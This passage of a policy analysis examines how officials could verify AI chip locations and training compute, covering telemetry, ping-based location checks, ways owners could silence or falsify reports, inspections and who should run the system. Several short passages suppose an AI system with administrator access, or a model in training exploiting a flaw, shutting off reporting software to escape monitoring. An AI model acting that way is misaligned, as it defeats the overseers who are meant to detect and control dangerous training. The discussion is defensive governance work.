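Even if officials can't classify a job with confidence, they can use the formula from the first section to estimate how much computation a cluster is doing. Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and assume they reach 40% of that speed:

*100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP per day*

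At that rate, the cluster would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 29 days. The October 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above that amount.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|
| No change | 29 |
| The chips reach 30% of their peak speed | 39 |
| Only half the chips work on the run | 58 |
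| The chips are B200s, at about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second | 13 |
| Officials mistake a "100% busy" reading for 100% of peak speed | 12 |

Telemetry can show how many chips are enrolled, which model they are and how long they have been active. Officials can look up the peak speed of that chip model, but they have to assume which type of arithmetic the chips are using. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so using the wrong speed could double or halve the estimate of total computation.

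The fraction of peak speed is easy to misread. The standard utilization figure shows how busy a GPU is, but a GPU can be busy all the time while doing much less arithmetic than its maximum. The share of time that the tensor cores are active is a better guide, though an imperfect one, because a tensor core can count as active without working at full speed. Power draw offers a rough check. If an operator reported almost no tensor core activity from GPUs drawing close to their maximum power, officials would have good reason to ask why.

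Because Fleet Intelligence keeps data for a year by default, officials could also add up past activity. If a cluster had been running at the example's rate for ten days, it would have performed about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and would need another 19 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup>.

However, telemetry can't show that all the computation went into one model, so officials would have to assume this or get evidence from the operator. They would also have to assume that the developer wasn't using chips outside the system and hadn't started from an already trained model. A run that looked small might be the last stage of a much larger one. The estimate is therefore most reliable as an upper limit on how much computation the observed chips contributed to a model. It doesn't measure how dangerous the resulting model is, and Avellar and Grunewald caution that some of the most worrying uses, such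 as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computation.

### Stronger evidence of use

Three proposals would give officials better evidence than ordinary telemetry. The dates for the two hardware proposals use CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years and assume that work starts now.

| Proposal | What it would reveal | What it needs | When it could exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed workload records | How much work a chip did and, in fuller versions, which model it was training | Activity counters that the chip can sign, and the developer's records for the fuller versions | Mid-2028 to late 2030 for a version that resists tampering |
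| Dedicated security processors | Activity, power and perhaps network traffic, measured separately from the host | New chips or circuit boards, with their own keys and sensors | Mid-2028 to late 2030, in new hardware |
| Cloud provisioning audits | How much computation each customer received | Cloud companies' billing and usage records, and a duty to report them | About one year |

Nvidia's GPUs already sign measurements of their firmware, so they could in principle also sign a count of the operations they have performed. The GPU's security processor would need to read the activity counters without going through the driver. Officials could then calculate the total computation from a number that the operator's server couldn't alter unnoticed. A simple version might be possible through a firmware update if existing chips have the right internal connections, but Nvidia has not published enough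 of its design for outsiders to know.

A count would not identify the job, but the weight snapshots that Shavit proposed could. Snapshots could also help detect reinforcement learning. If a chip that supposedly served a finished model held different weights every hour, officials would know that the model was still changing. Checking snapshots against the developer's training transcript would be more useful for confirming an explanation than for first detecting a problem.

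A dedicated security processor would be a small separate chip that measured the accelerator's activity and power, signed the results and sent them without relying on the host. It could also answer landmark servers quickly and consistently, which would make location checks more accurate. But it would have to be built into new hardware, so the millions of accelerators already in use would lack one for years. An attacker with physical access might try to disconnect its sensors or feed them false signals.

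Nvidia has taken a small step in this direction. Its release notes refer to an "out-of-band collector", which normally means software that reads data from a server's management controller instead of its main operating system. A management controller is a small computer that lets administrators monitor a server even when the main system has crashed. The collector provides a second source of readings, but the operator usually controls the management controller too.

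Cloud provisioning audits need no new hardware. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, a cloud company collects its records of which customer used which chips and calculates each customer's total with the same formula as above. If it can't measure utilization, it can assume a standard figure or estimate it from power use. It then checks the totals against the hours it billed and reports them to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. To limit the burden, BIS could apply the rule only to customers above a certain number of GPU-hours.

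These audits would help establish who is using the chips, which neither location checks nor Fleet Intelligence can do. The name on an account may still belong to a shell company. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking whether a customer's declared use fits its line of business, since a small biology laboratory with an enormous computing bill would stand out. They rate this check as weak on its own because a determined buyer could create or acquire a company with a plausible reason to use that much computation.

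Twice-yearly reports would be too slow for an emergency, since a 29-day training run could begin and end between two of them. The delay comes from the reporting schedule, because cloud companies need up-to-date usage records to bill their customers. A rule that let officials request current records for the largest customers could shorten the wait to hours.

A customer could also divide its work among several cloud providers. If it rented 20,000 chips from each of five providers, each would report only a fifth of the total. Moving data between providers would slow down an ordinary training run, but it would matter less for reinforcement learning, where separate sites can produce attempts independently. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose a system for cloud providers to share information, like the ones banks use to detect fraud.

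According to a July 2026 assessment of the law, BIS did not directly regulate cloud access to chips, although it could set conditions when it licensed chip exports. The November rules make those conditions more useful, because sales to five countries with many potential cloud customers now need a license. BIS already requires data centers in one of its trusted-buyer programs to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. It could add a similar requirement to new licenses, with reports covering how much computation each customer uses as well as the number of chips.

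## How reporting can be switched off, blocked or falsified

Every check described so far depends on the chip, its server or its owner continuing to send accurate information. The owner can stop sending it or falsify it. The table compares the main ways this can happen. The monitor is the company or government agency that receives the reports.

| Failure | Who could cause it | Cost | What the monitor would see | How soon |
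|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone stops the reporting software | Anyone who administers the server | Almost nothing | The machine goes offline | Minutes |
| A firewall blocks the messages | Whoever runs the site's network | Nothing | No replies | At the next check |
| The site is offline by design | The operator | The inconvenience of an isolated network | No replies from the start | Immediately, but only an audit can show more |
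| Power or network fault | Nobody deliberately | None | Many machines go offline together | Minutes |
| False activity readings | Anyone who administers the server | Some programming | Plausible readings | Perhaps never |
| Added delay | Whoever controls the chip's connection | Very little | A wider possible region | Hours or days, to rule out congestion |
| Unusually fast private link | A company or state that can lease one | Thousands of dollars a month or more | A plausible but wrong location | Perhaps never |
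| Stolen key | Someone with the chip and specialized tools | High for each chip | Valid replies | Perhaps never |
| Captured landmark server | Skilled hackers or a local government | High, but it affects many chips | Wrong distances for many chips | When landmarks disagree |

### Silence

A data center can stop reporting without special skill. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence agent runs as an ordinary background program on each server. According to Nvidia's *Usage* page, an administrator can stop the program or unenroll the machine, which then sends Nvidia no data until somebody enrolls it again. Nvidia provides this option for routine tasks such as retiring a machine. The agent also has an offline mode, which saves readings to a file at sites without network access.

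The GPU can keep working in the meantime, because the agent only reads data and isn't needed for training. Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds to use the service but has not said what will happen to those that decline, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia could refuse to sell them more chips, which would worry a company that planned to expand but not one that already had enough for its training run.

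Timed location checks can fail even if nobody tampers with them. The IAPS follow-up notes that ordinary firewalls typically block the outside messages these checks rely on, so chip owners would have to change their network settings to let the messages through. Until they did, the checks would get no response, even if the owner had nothing to hide.

Some data centers are air-gapped, meaning they are deliberately disconnected from outside networks, usually because the owner handles secret or sensitive data. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, points out that the bill's option of periodic on-site audits protects such sites. Officials could keep a list of them so that missing reports caused no alarm. But officials would know least about these sites in an emergency, because the latest audit could be months old.

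Software faults can also stop an honest operator's reports. Nvidia's release notes list one bug that stopped the agent from sending data when the GPU's driver froze, and another that kept a server from sending its first inventory if the software couldn't detect one of its GPUs. Nvidia has fixed both, but new versions may introduce new faults.

The person who administers a server can stop it from reporting, and so could an AI system with the same access. A developer might give an AI agent that access to manage the cluster, or a model in training might gain it by exploiting a security flaw. Nvidia would see the same thing whether an AI or a technician had stopped the software. Officials who fear that a model is acting against its developer's wishes should therefore not rely on software running on the developer's own servers. They could trust a landmark server's record of when the replies stopped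 more, provided the AI had no access to that server.

Fleet Intelligence already has some tools for detecting machines that stop reporting. The agent regularly signals that it is running, and Nvidia's servers record when each machine last made contact. A chart shows the percentage of machines online over the past 10 days. Operators can also have the service automatically remove machines that have been offline for a set period, though this option is off by default. Nvidia keeps a record of removed machines, which officials should ask to see, because a dashboard that shows every machine online might no longer include the ones that stopped reporting.

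At the default rate of one report a minute, a stopped agent should be noticeable within minutes. With only daily attestation, a stoppage could go undetected for almost a day. In that time, the cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example could complete about 3.5% of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run.

### False answers

An operator who stops reporting leaves a gap in the record. A false report can be worse, because officials may have no reason to investigate it. Power and activity readings are the easiest to falsify, since the GPU doesn't sign them and they pass through the operator's server. A chip's location is harder to falsify, because the GPU must sign its reply to a location check and the reply can't travel faster than light.

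The simplest way to interfere with a location check is to delay the reply, which enlarges the area where the chip could be. Delaying the reply can't help a chip in China pass a test that requires it to prove it is somewhere else.

Added delay is more of a problem for systems that calculate a single most likely location. Brass and Aarne cite a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues, in which added delay could move the estimated location by up to 1,000 kilometers with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Smaller shifts were even less likely to be noticed. An owner who had declared a chip in Gdansk could therefore quite easily hide it in Kaliningrad, 100 kilometers away. Passing off a chip in South Africa as one in Canada would be much harder. If the owner delayed every reply enough to make both places possible, the region where the chip could be would cover much of the world, which AI Frontiers notes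 would itself be a warning sign. The owner could instead delay replies to some landmarks more than others, but would need to know where the landmarks were and keep the delays consistent. Brass and Aarne think a determined government could do this.

A private link can have the opposite effect, making a chip look closer than it is. In the earlier example of a 12-millisecond reply, a chip on a direct private fiber line could be almost 1,200 kilometers away, even though the estimate would place it within 700 kilometers. Because landmarks are rarely spread evenly around a chip, faster replies can also pull its estimated location toward the area with the most landmarks. The system may then assign higher confidence to the wrong location.

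Brass and Aarne found that researchers had generally assumed nobody would use such links, so nobody had calculated how far they could shift a chip's apparent location. Cost is unlikely to deter a serious smuggler. Brass and Aarne roughly estimate that leasing a fiber between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month. By comparison, 5,000 GPUs at $35,000 each are worth $175 million.

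A thief who extracted a chip's private key could get around even the speed-of-light limit, because another computer could answer for the chip from anywhere and the monitor would receive a valid signature from a plausible place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers protecting this key the main security problem for location checks built into chips. However, each GPU has its own key, so the thief would have to extract thousands to hide a large cluster. Tee and Happel proposed identifying GPUs by their physical quirks partly because of this danger.

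Someone who captured a landmark server could falsify the measurements of every chip it timed. According to research cited by Brass and Aarne, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift a chip's estimated location by about 700 kilometers. Landmarks on the attacker's own territory are especially vulnerable because the attacker can physically reach them. Officials therefore face a difficult choice, because landmarks near a restricted country also give the most useful measurements.

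### Defenses against false answers

The time limits described earlier remove most of the benefit of adding delay, because an owner has to explain why a chip exceeded its limit. A limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum remains valid even if the owner uses a private link.

A chip registry makes it harder to find a believable false location. A smuggler with GPUs in Shenzhen would have trouble making them appear to be in Johor, more than 2,000 kilometers away. Brass and Aarne explain that smugglers would do better to acquire chips registered within a few hundred kilometers of where they meant to use them. That would limit which shell companies and distributors they could use and give investigators a smaller area to watch.

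More landmarks near the declared location would also help, although each is another possible target. The IAPS follow-up suggests running landmarks in protected computing environments that can attest to their own software. It also favors methods that remain accurate when attackers control some landmarks. Spreading the landmarks across several hosting companies and regions would make it more expensive to overwhelm them all with traffic.

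Repeated checks force a dishonest owner to keep the false location consistent. If each check had an independent 74% chance of missing the deception, the chance that ten checks would all miss it would be about 5%. The real chance would probably be higher, because a trick that worked once could well work again under the same conditions. Varying the timing and the landmarks would make the checks more independent.

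### Whom the system would stop

Brass and Aarne borrow three levels of adversary from CNAS. The levels differ in how much an adversary will spend and how much it minds getting caught.

Even an imperfect system should deter a minimally adversarial owner, such as a large American technology company, which would spend little on cheating and badly wants to avoid discovery. A covertly adversarial owner, such as an international shell company, will spend much more but still wants to stay hidden. Brass and Aarne think location checks would probably deter it too, because it would struggle to make every answer consistent. An openly adversarial owner, such as a hostile government's intelligence agency, will spend a great deal and doesn't care about being discovered. The checks would not stop it, but they would make an illicit cluster more expensive to run and might sometimes reveal one.

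The judgment about covert adversaries is somewhat optimistic. Brass and Aarne acknowledge that location checks won't always work against an owner at this level, and think such cases call for exceptionally secure software or hardware. They argue that an imperfect system is still worth using because it would catch some people, much as a spam filter is useful even though some spam gets through. That is reasonable for smuggling, where each additional shipment caught is a gain. But in an emergency, officials might be worried about one particular cluster, and its owner could be among those the system missed.

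Scher and Thiergart think location checks would probably need chips with better protection against tampering by hostile governments. Physical inspections could begin immediately and replace many of the technical methods, but only if the governments concerned allowed them.

These levels also fit smuggling better than a rushed training run. Smugglers' customers want to use their chips for years, so the deception has to last that long. A developer with 100,000 H100s might need it to last only a month. If its leaders thought the finished model would be worth more than any later penalty, they might not mind getting caught afterward. In that respect the company would resemble an openly adversarial government, but it wouldn't need the same technical resources because it could simply stop reporting. An AI system with administrator access might not be deterred by penalties either. It couldn't open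 a chip to extract its key, but it could stop a server from reporting without doing so.

### False alarms

Chips also go silent because they break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which found that technicians replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs each year. At that rate, a million chips would produce:

*1,000,000 × 0.0045 ÷ 365 ≈ 12 permanent silences per day*

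The 0.45% rate is only a rough guide. It amounted to about five GPUs a year in the study, and it could be quite different in a data center with other equipment or heavier use. But any system that covered a million chips would regularly have to deal with missing ones, and a landmark server can't distinguish a broken chip from one that somebody has stolen and kept offline.

Owners could account for most of these chips by reporting each replacement to the registry, with proof that they had returned or destroyed the old one. Auditors could then compare the total with the expected number. At the study's rate, a site with 5,000 GPUs would need about 22 replacements a year. Auditors would have little reason to suspect an owner that reported 28, but if it reported 70, they should ask to see the broken chips. A thief could still hide a few GPUs among the genuine failures, but not enough for frontier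 training.

Temporary silences would be much more common. If every server were offline for an hour of maintenance each month, about 1,400 of a million GPUs would be silent at any moment. Monitors should also group GPUs by server, so that eight GPUs cut off by one loose network cable count as one problem.

A whole site going silent is far more informative than a single chip doing so. At the study's rate, a site with 5,000 GPUs would permanently lose one about every 16 days. If all 5,000 stopped answering in the same minute, separate hardware faults could not plausibly explain it. They would have to share a cause, such as a power cut, a broken network connection, a faulty software update, planned maintenance or a decision to stop reporting.

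Officials can check several of these explanations without relying on the operator. The electricity company should know about a power cut, and the internet provider should know whether the connection is working. If sites belonging to several unrelated companies stop reporting at the same time, the monitoring service has probably failed. If the power and network are working and nobody announced maintenance, officials have good reason to suspect that someone deliberately stopped the reports.

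Most such outages would still have innocent causes. If a government monitored 200 large sites and each lost contact twice a year, it would see slightly more than one outage a day. Officials could make a phone call about each one, but they could not carry out an inspection abroad every time. They could prioritize outages by the size of the site. At the rate used earlier, 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, while 100,000 could do it in 29 days.

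It is easier to notice when many chips stop reporting at once than when they stop a few at a time. Officials should therefore watch for large outages and also compare the number of chips reporting each month with the number in the registry.

### What officials can do after a silence

Suppose a site with 5,000 GPUs in Johor stops reporting at noon on Monday. The easiest response is to repeat the check, which takes seconds, and ask the operator what happened. If the cause was a brief network fault, the GPUs should soon respond and attest to their identity again.

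If the GPUs started reporting again, that would not show what they had done in the meantime. Fleet Intelligence records each GPU's total energy use, so a large increase between the last reading before the gap and the first one after it would suggest that the GPU had been working, provided nobody had reset or altered the figure. If the GPUs didn't respond to the second check either, officials would learn little, because broken, disconnected and hidden chips would all fail to respond.

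A live video walkthrough could follow on Monday afternoon if the operator had agreed to one in advance. In the version Avellar and Grunewald describe, an employee carries a camera through the data center while an auditor chooses which racks to see, asks staff to open some of the servers, and compares serial numbers with the registry. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as medium.

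The main danger is a convincing AI-generated video. The auditor can make one harder to produce by asking the employee to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code. The camera can also sign its footage with a key stored in its hardware. These measures help show that the video is live and genuine, but they don't show what the GPUs are computing. A replica server like those in the Super Micro case may also look real on camera.

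Permanent cameras could provide evidence sooner, because nobody would have to arrange a visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses cameras in tamper-indicating containers to watch nuclear material, and UN inspectors once installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands in Iraq. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone tampering with one would appear on the other's recording. The operator would have to agree to the cameras long before any emergency.

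Officials could also choose GPUs at random from the registry and demand that the operator send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method highly because it tests whether the operator has the chips. Data centers already replace faulty GPUs, so they know how to remove them, and BIS could lend the operator spares in the meantime.

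How many GPUs officials need to request depends on how many they think are missing. If 1,000 of the 5,000 were gone, requesting ten at random would have about an 89% chance of including a missing one. If only 50 were gone, the chance would fall to about 10%, and officials would have to request nearly 300 to raise it to 95%.

Return requests have other weaknesses. Two days might be long enough to bring a few chips back from another country. Avellar and Grunewald propose requiring an established shipping company, which would make it harder to send a chip from a prohibited location. Embassy staff would need secure storage and enough training to recognize replicas or swapped serial numbers. Removing a single GPU may also be harder in newer systems that combine several processors on one board. And a GPU that arrived on time would show only that the operator had access to it, not what it had been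 computing.

An on-site inspection would give officials the best evidence, but it is also the slowest and most expensive option, particularly abroad, where inspectors need the local government's permission. Avellar and Grunewald advise checking the identity of every company representative against a list submitted beforehand. They add that an inspection can be useful even without accurate records. For example, an inspector could see without a list of serial numbers that a building couldn't hold the tens of thousands of GPUs a company claims to have there.

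This follow-up wouldn't help with chips that officials don't know about. Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program before the early 1990s, partly because it concentrated on inspecting individual facilities. The agency later began considering a wider range of information about each country. Officials who sent every available inspector to the silent site in Johor could make a similar mistake if the training run was somewhere else.

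A dangerous training run could continue during even the faster steps. A two-day return request would take up about 7% of the 29-day run in the earlier example. Officials who already had strong evidence of danger would do better to start several of these steps at once than to wait for each one to fail.

### Making chips depend on reporting

A chip's owner would lose much more by stopping its reports if the chip had to pass regular checks to keep working. The IAPS follow-up suggests that chips could slow down or stop after repeated failures, but only once thorough testing had shown the system to be accurate and secure. It adds that future chips might need stronger protection against tampering. AI Frontiers also predicts that disabling chips outside approved places would take more technical work than locating them.

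The government or manufacturer would have to decide how long a chip could keep working without passing a location check. If the limit were 30 days, a developer could pass one check, disconnect the cluster and finish a 29-day training run. If it were an hour, an ordinary network fault could shut down a data center that ran services for hospitals or banks. A limit of one or two days might be reasonable for large clusters, but an outage could last longer.

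False alarms would also do more damage in a system that slows chips down than in one that only reports. If one chip in 1,000 were slowed by mistake, a cluster of 20,000 would have 20 slow chips. GPUs in a large training run often have to wait for the slowest one, so those 20 could hold up all the others.

Restricting the connections between chips might be a milder penalty than switching them off. To verify that data centers aren't carrying out large training runs, Scher and Thiergart propose a limit that lets a group of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but exchange very little data with anything outside the group. The group could still answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently join thousands of other chips in a training run. If a chip that missed its checks automatically came under the same limit, the owner could keep many services running while investigating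 the fault. The limit would be less effective against reinforcement learning, because chips that only generate attempts at tasks need much less communication.

The objection to all these penalties is that they turn a reporting system into a control system. Brass and Aarne present location verification as a way for owners to make believable claims about their chips, not for outsiders to monitor the chips against the owners' wishes. This makes verification easier for foreign customers to accept, but it also lets them stop cooperating. If chips needed approval to keep working, customers would depend on the company or agency that issued it, and the US government might pressure that issuer to withhold approval in a political dispute.

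Making chips depend on the landmark servers could also let attackers interrupt AI services around the world by disabling those servers. The same attack today would deprive officials of information. Nvidia opposes kill switches, and the June version of the Chip Security Act does not direct Commerce to require them. Transformer reports a concern that tracking requirements could lead foreign buyers to choose Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, even though their chips are less capable.

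Governments can penalize operators for missing reports without building the penalty into the chip. BIS could make reporting a condition of an export license, give operators a few hours to explain an outage, and refuse new chips to companies that repeatedly failed to explain. Nvidia could put similar terms in its sales contracts. Mistakes would be easier to correct than with a built-in penalty, because a person would decide whether to impose these. The penalties would probably work well against companies that expected to buy chips for years. They would do little to stop a developer that needed its existing chips for only one more month, and nothing to stop an AI system that had taken control of the servers and whose goals didn't depend on its developer buying more.

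## Who runs the system and who sees the data

An operator has to run the landmark servers, keep the results and follow up when chips stop reporting. Nvidia now does much of this for Fleet Intelligence customers, but the Chip Security Act would leave the choice of operator open. The table compares four candidates. Its response times are rough estimates and assume that the operator cooperates.

| Operator | What it would hold | Incentives | Capacity | Time to answer a government |
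|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Certificates, sales records and readings from enrolled machines | Wants to sell chips, but also to avoid penalties and tighter export rules | Nvidia already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs | Minutes to hours |
| BIS | License records, intelligence, inspection results and perhaps a chip registry | Has to enforce the controls, but under an administration that also wants exports | Few staff, and no planned team to watch incoming data | Minutes for data it already receives, days if it has to ask companies |
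| Accredited private auditors | Reply times and inspection reports for the sites they cover | Want repeat business from whoever pays them | Could hire quickly once an accreditation scheme existed | Hours if they monitor continuously, weeks if they only make visits |
| International body | A registry and audit results from member countries | Needs its members' support | Does not exist yet | Days or longer if members have to agree |

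### The chipmaker

Every other operator would depend on the chipmaker. The security processor in an Nvidia GPU accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so if location checks near a border need the GPU to sign its responses faster, Nvidia has to supply the update. BIS could order Nvidia to make the change but couldn't make it itself. Attestation also depends on Nvidia's certificates and reference values.

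Nvidia also has commercial leverage over cloud providers. Those in Southeast Asia reportedly have to join its monitoring program to qualify for official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia is also creating a team to test the national security risks of its products, services and customers, Martin reports.

However, Nvidia earns money from a chip even if the buyer smuggles it. According to the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, David Sacks said as White House AI czar that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". At the earlier figure of $35,000 a chip, the final buyers would have paid about $16 billion for the 450,000 chips thought to have been smuggled in 2024 and 2025, though middlemen would have kept some of that.

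Nvidia has also played down the smuggling, calling it "a drop in the bucket" before Huang acknowledged it to the Senate in December, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Martin cites news reports of a relationship between Huang and a technology executive whom US officials believe to be a Chinese spy, and whose former employer is under investigation for smuggling GPUs. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. Nvidia would have a conflict of interest under any chief executive.

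Nvidia does have reasons to catch smugglers. BIS's November rules made it harder for the company to sell to five countries because of the risk of diversion, and more smuggling could bring more rules. Nvidia is probably telling the truth when it reports one of its own customers, because it may lose sales by doing so, but somebody else should check its claims that all of a customer's chips are in place.

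Nvidia could supply the firmware and certificates while another organization ran the landmark servers and verified the signatures. Intel's attestation service already does part of this. The outside operator would still have to trust Nvidia not to certify a device that isn't a real GPU. If the operator received a list of certificates when the chips were sold, it could at least notice later additions.

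### BIS

BIS already has much of the information needed to interpret a chip's location. According to Tavenner, it finds diversion through trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary disclosures and inspections abroad. Location alone can be ambiguous. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a GPU in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The article concludes that location data would be useful only with a level of international control that doesn't exist. That is too pessimistic about checks that only have to show a chip isn't in China, but in an emergency officials would need to know who was using the GPU in Singapore.

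Controls built into chips can't replace enforcement by institutions, because somebody still has to investigate the alarms. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, examines whether such a replacement is possible. The bill's sponsors conceded in a March 2026 letter, published by Senator Tom Cotton's office, that "no tool is foolproof". BIS could hire a contractor to run the landmark servers, but it would need more investigators of its own.

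Foreign customers might object to BIS more than to any other operator. In August 2025, Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* relayed a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in shipments of advanced chips that they thought smugglers might divert. Openly pinging every chip is quite different from hiding trackers in suspicious shipments, but customers who know about the hidden trackers may not believe official promises about pinging. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies have valid commercial reasons to verify locations, but objects that a government mandate would make American AI technology look as if Washington controlled it.

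### Private auditors

Accredited companies could run the landmark servers, inspect data centers, or do both. According to Tavenner, the CSET researchers judged verification methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Inventory software, video inspections and mail-in inspections fell short on security, so an auditor who relied only on the customer's own inventory software would not meet CSET's criteria. Avellar and Grunewald were more favorable to mail-in inspections, such as sending chips to an embassy.

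CSET simulated more than 10 million combinations of conditions and found that pings are more cost-effective than physical inspections. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings under any of those combinations.

Auditors may go easy on the companies that pay them. BIS could reduce this risk by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a fee on exports. Even an honest inspection can go out of date quickly. The American Security Fund and GeoComply (2026) cite a report in The Information that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, used banned chips first installed in data centers in other countries. Companies that develop server equipment inspected the chips there, and then somebody dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. Regular pings would have shown that the chips had stopped responding.

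The companies that sell tracking also have an interest in the law. GeoComply sells a chip tracking service and offers demonstrations on its web page *Location verification for export controls*. In February 2026 it joined the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, in urging Congress to pass the Chip Security Act. In their joint paper, they say location verification would probably become the main way to comply, which would create a market for GeoComply's product.

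The paper also overstates the technology's security. It calls making a chip appear closer to a server "physically impossible", but someone could do this with stolen keys, or with fast private links if the system uses anything more precise than the speed-of-light limit. GeoComply's commercial interest doesn't make its argument for pings wrong, and CSET, which had no tracking service to sell, reached a similar conclusion. But that interest is a good reason for BIS to test each product's error rate before accrediting it.

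### An international body

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA. Countries would first give advanced chips unique identifiers and enter them in a registry. They would then track each change of owner, conduct random audits and eventually add security features to the chips. A country without an approved system for regulating frontier AI couldn't import advanced chips, which would give governments a reason to join.

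Such an agency could cover chips in the United States, which the Chip Security Act leaves out. It might also be easier for foreign customers to accept. The American Security Fund and GeoComply want "trusted entities" in friendly countries to control the landmark servers, but a company in Malaysia may not trust the same entities as the US government.

An agency could learn about most new chips from a few firms because the chip industry is unusually concentrated. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear-related goods under international supply controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. The agency would still need governments to admit its inspectors, and a government hiding a training run could delay them. Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build, so an official facing an emergency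 in 2027 would have to rely on the other three operators.

### The security objection

Critics argue that the system could make the chips less secure, whoever runs it. A hostile intelligence service could use a record of every exported AI chip, with its owner and address, to choose data centers for espionage or sabotage, or to find the computers that allied armed forces depend on. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism could get location data from sensitive government, military and infrastructure systems.

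The tracking mechanism could also give attackers a way to reach the chips. Code that accepts outside messages can contain mistakes, and if millions of chips run the same code, one mistake could expose them all. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy fears that an attacker could disable chips this way and endanger lives if hospitals or critical infrastructure depended on them. Older chips could keep the flaw long after export controls stopped applying to them.

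Both the Center and Nvidia cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It encrypted calls but gave the government a way to decrypt them. In 1994 an AT&T researcher found a major flaw in the access mechanism. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), Nvidia points out that CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems use its GPUs, and argues that a built-in control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. But Nvidia accepts optional monitoring software that the customer controls. Fleet Intelligence fitted that description in 2025, but Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds to use it, although they can still stop the software.

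The CAIS Action Fund replies that the Clipper chip let the government read private communications, while a ping only helps to show where a chip is. That distinction is fair, but the Fund also claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, when the bill only avoids requiring them.

The Fund's main technical argument is that pings would use the same secure channels as Nvidia's existing attestation service. This is largely true of the chip itself, because a basic location check can send the same request as attestation and time the response. The request does not let the sender read a customer's data or stop a job.

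Pings could still add other security risks. An owner can run attestation from inside its own network, but location checks would come repeatedly from dozens or hundreds of outside servers. An owner who opened a firewall to let them in would create a new path for attackers. A safer design would have the owner's server open the connection and receive the challenge through it. Faster signing might also require new code in the security processor, where a mistake could be especially damaging because the processor holds the chip's private key.

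A simple country-level check would add little risk for an owner that already sends attestation or telemetry to Nvidia, but more for one that sends nothing to outsiders. Officials could inspect the second kind of owner's sites instead.

Some of the Center's other objections apply better to the original bill than to the June amendment. The Center expects tracking to need extra components and slow the chips down, but the amendment relies mainly on software and firmware. Even if an hourly check occupied a whole GPU for half a second, it would use about 0.014% of the GPU's time. The amendment also leaves out chips in the United States, so sensitive American systems there wouldn't have to report. Those systems might still run the same firmware, so their owners should be able to turn tracking off.

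Reply times can misplace a chip by hundreds of kilometers, so they would be of little use to an attacker. A chip registry would be far more useful because it could contain street addresses. IAPS recommends combining pings with a centralized registry because that would help regulators most. The CAIS Action Fund tells critics that companies would keep the data unless there was a problem and that agencies would get no live feed. But the June amendment would let Commerce keep a registry, and officials worried about a dangerous training run would want a live feed.

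### China's response

On July 31, 2025, 11 weeks after Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act, China's cyber regulator said it had summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology" (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said he was "skeptical" because the regulator gave little detail, according to a news report that a reader quoted below Schneier's post. But American proposals to track chips had made the accusation easier to believe.

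Nvidia responded within a week with its "no backdoors" statement. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, wrote the statement, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Nvidia published it in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

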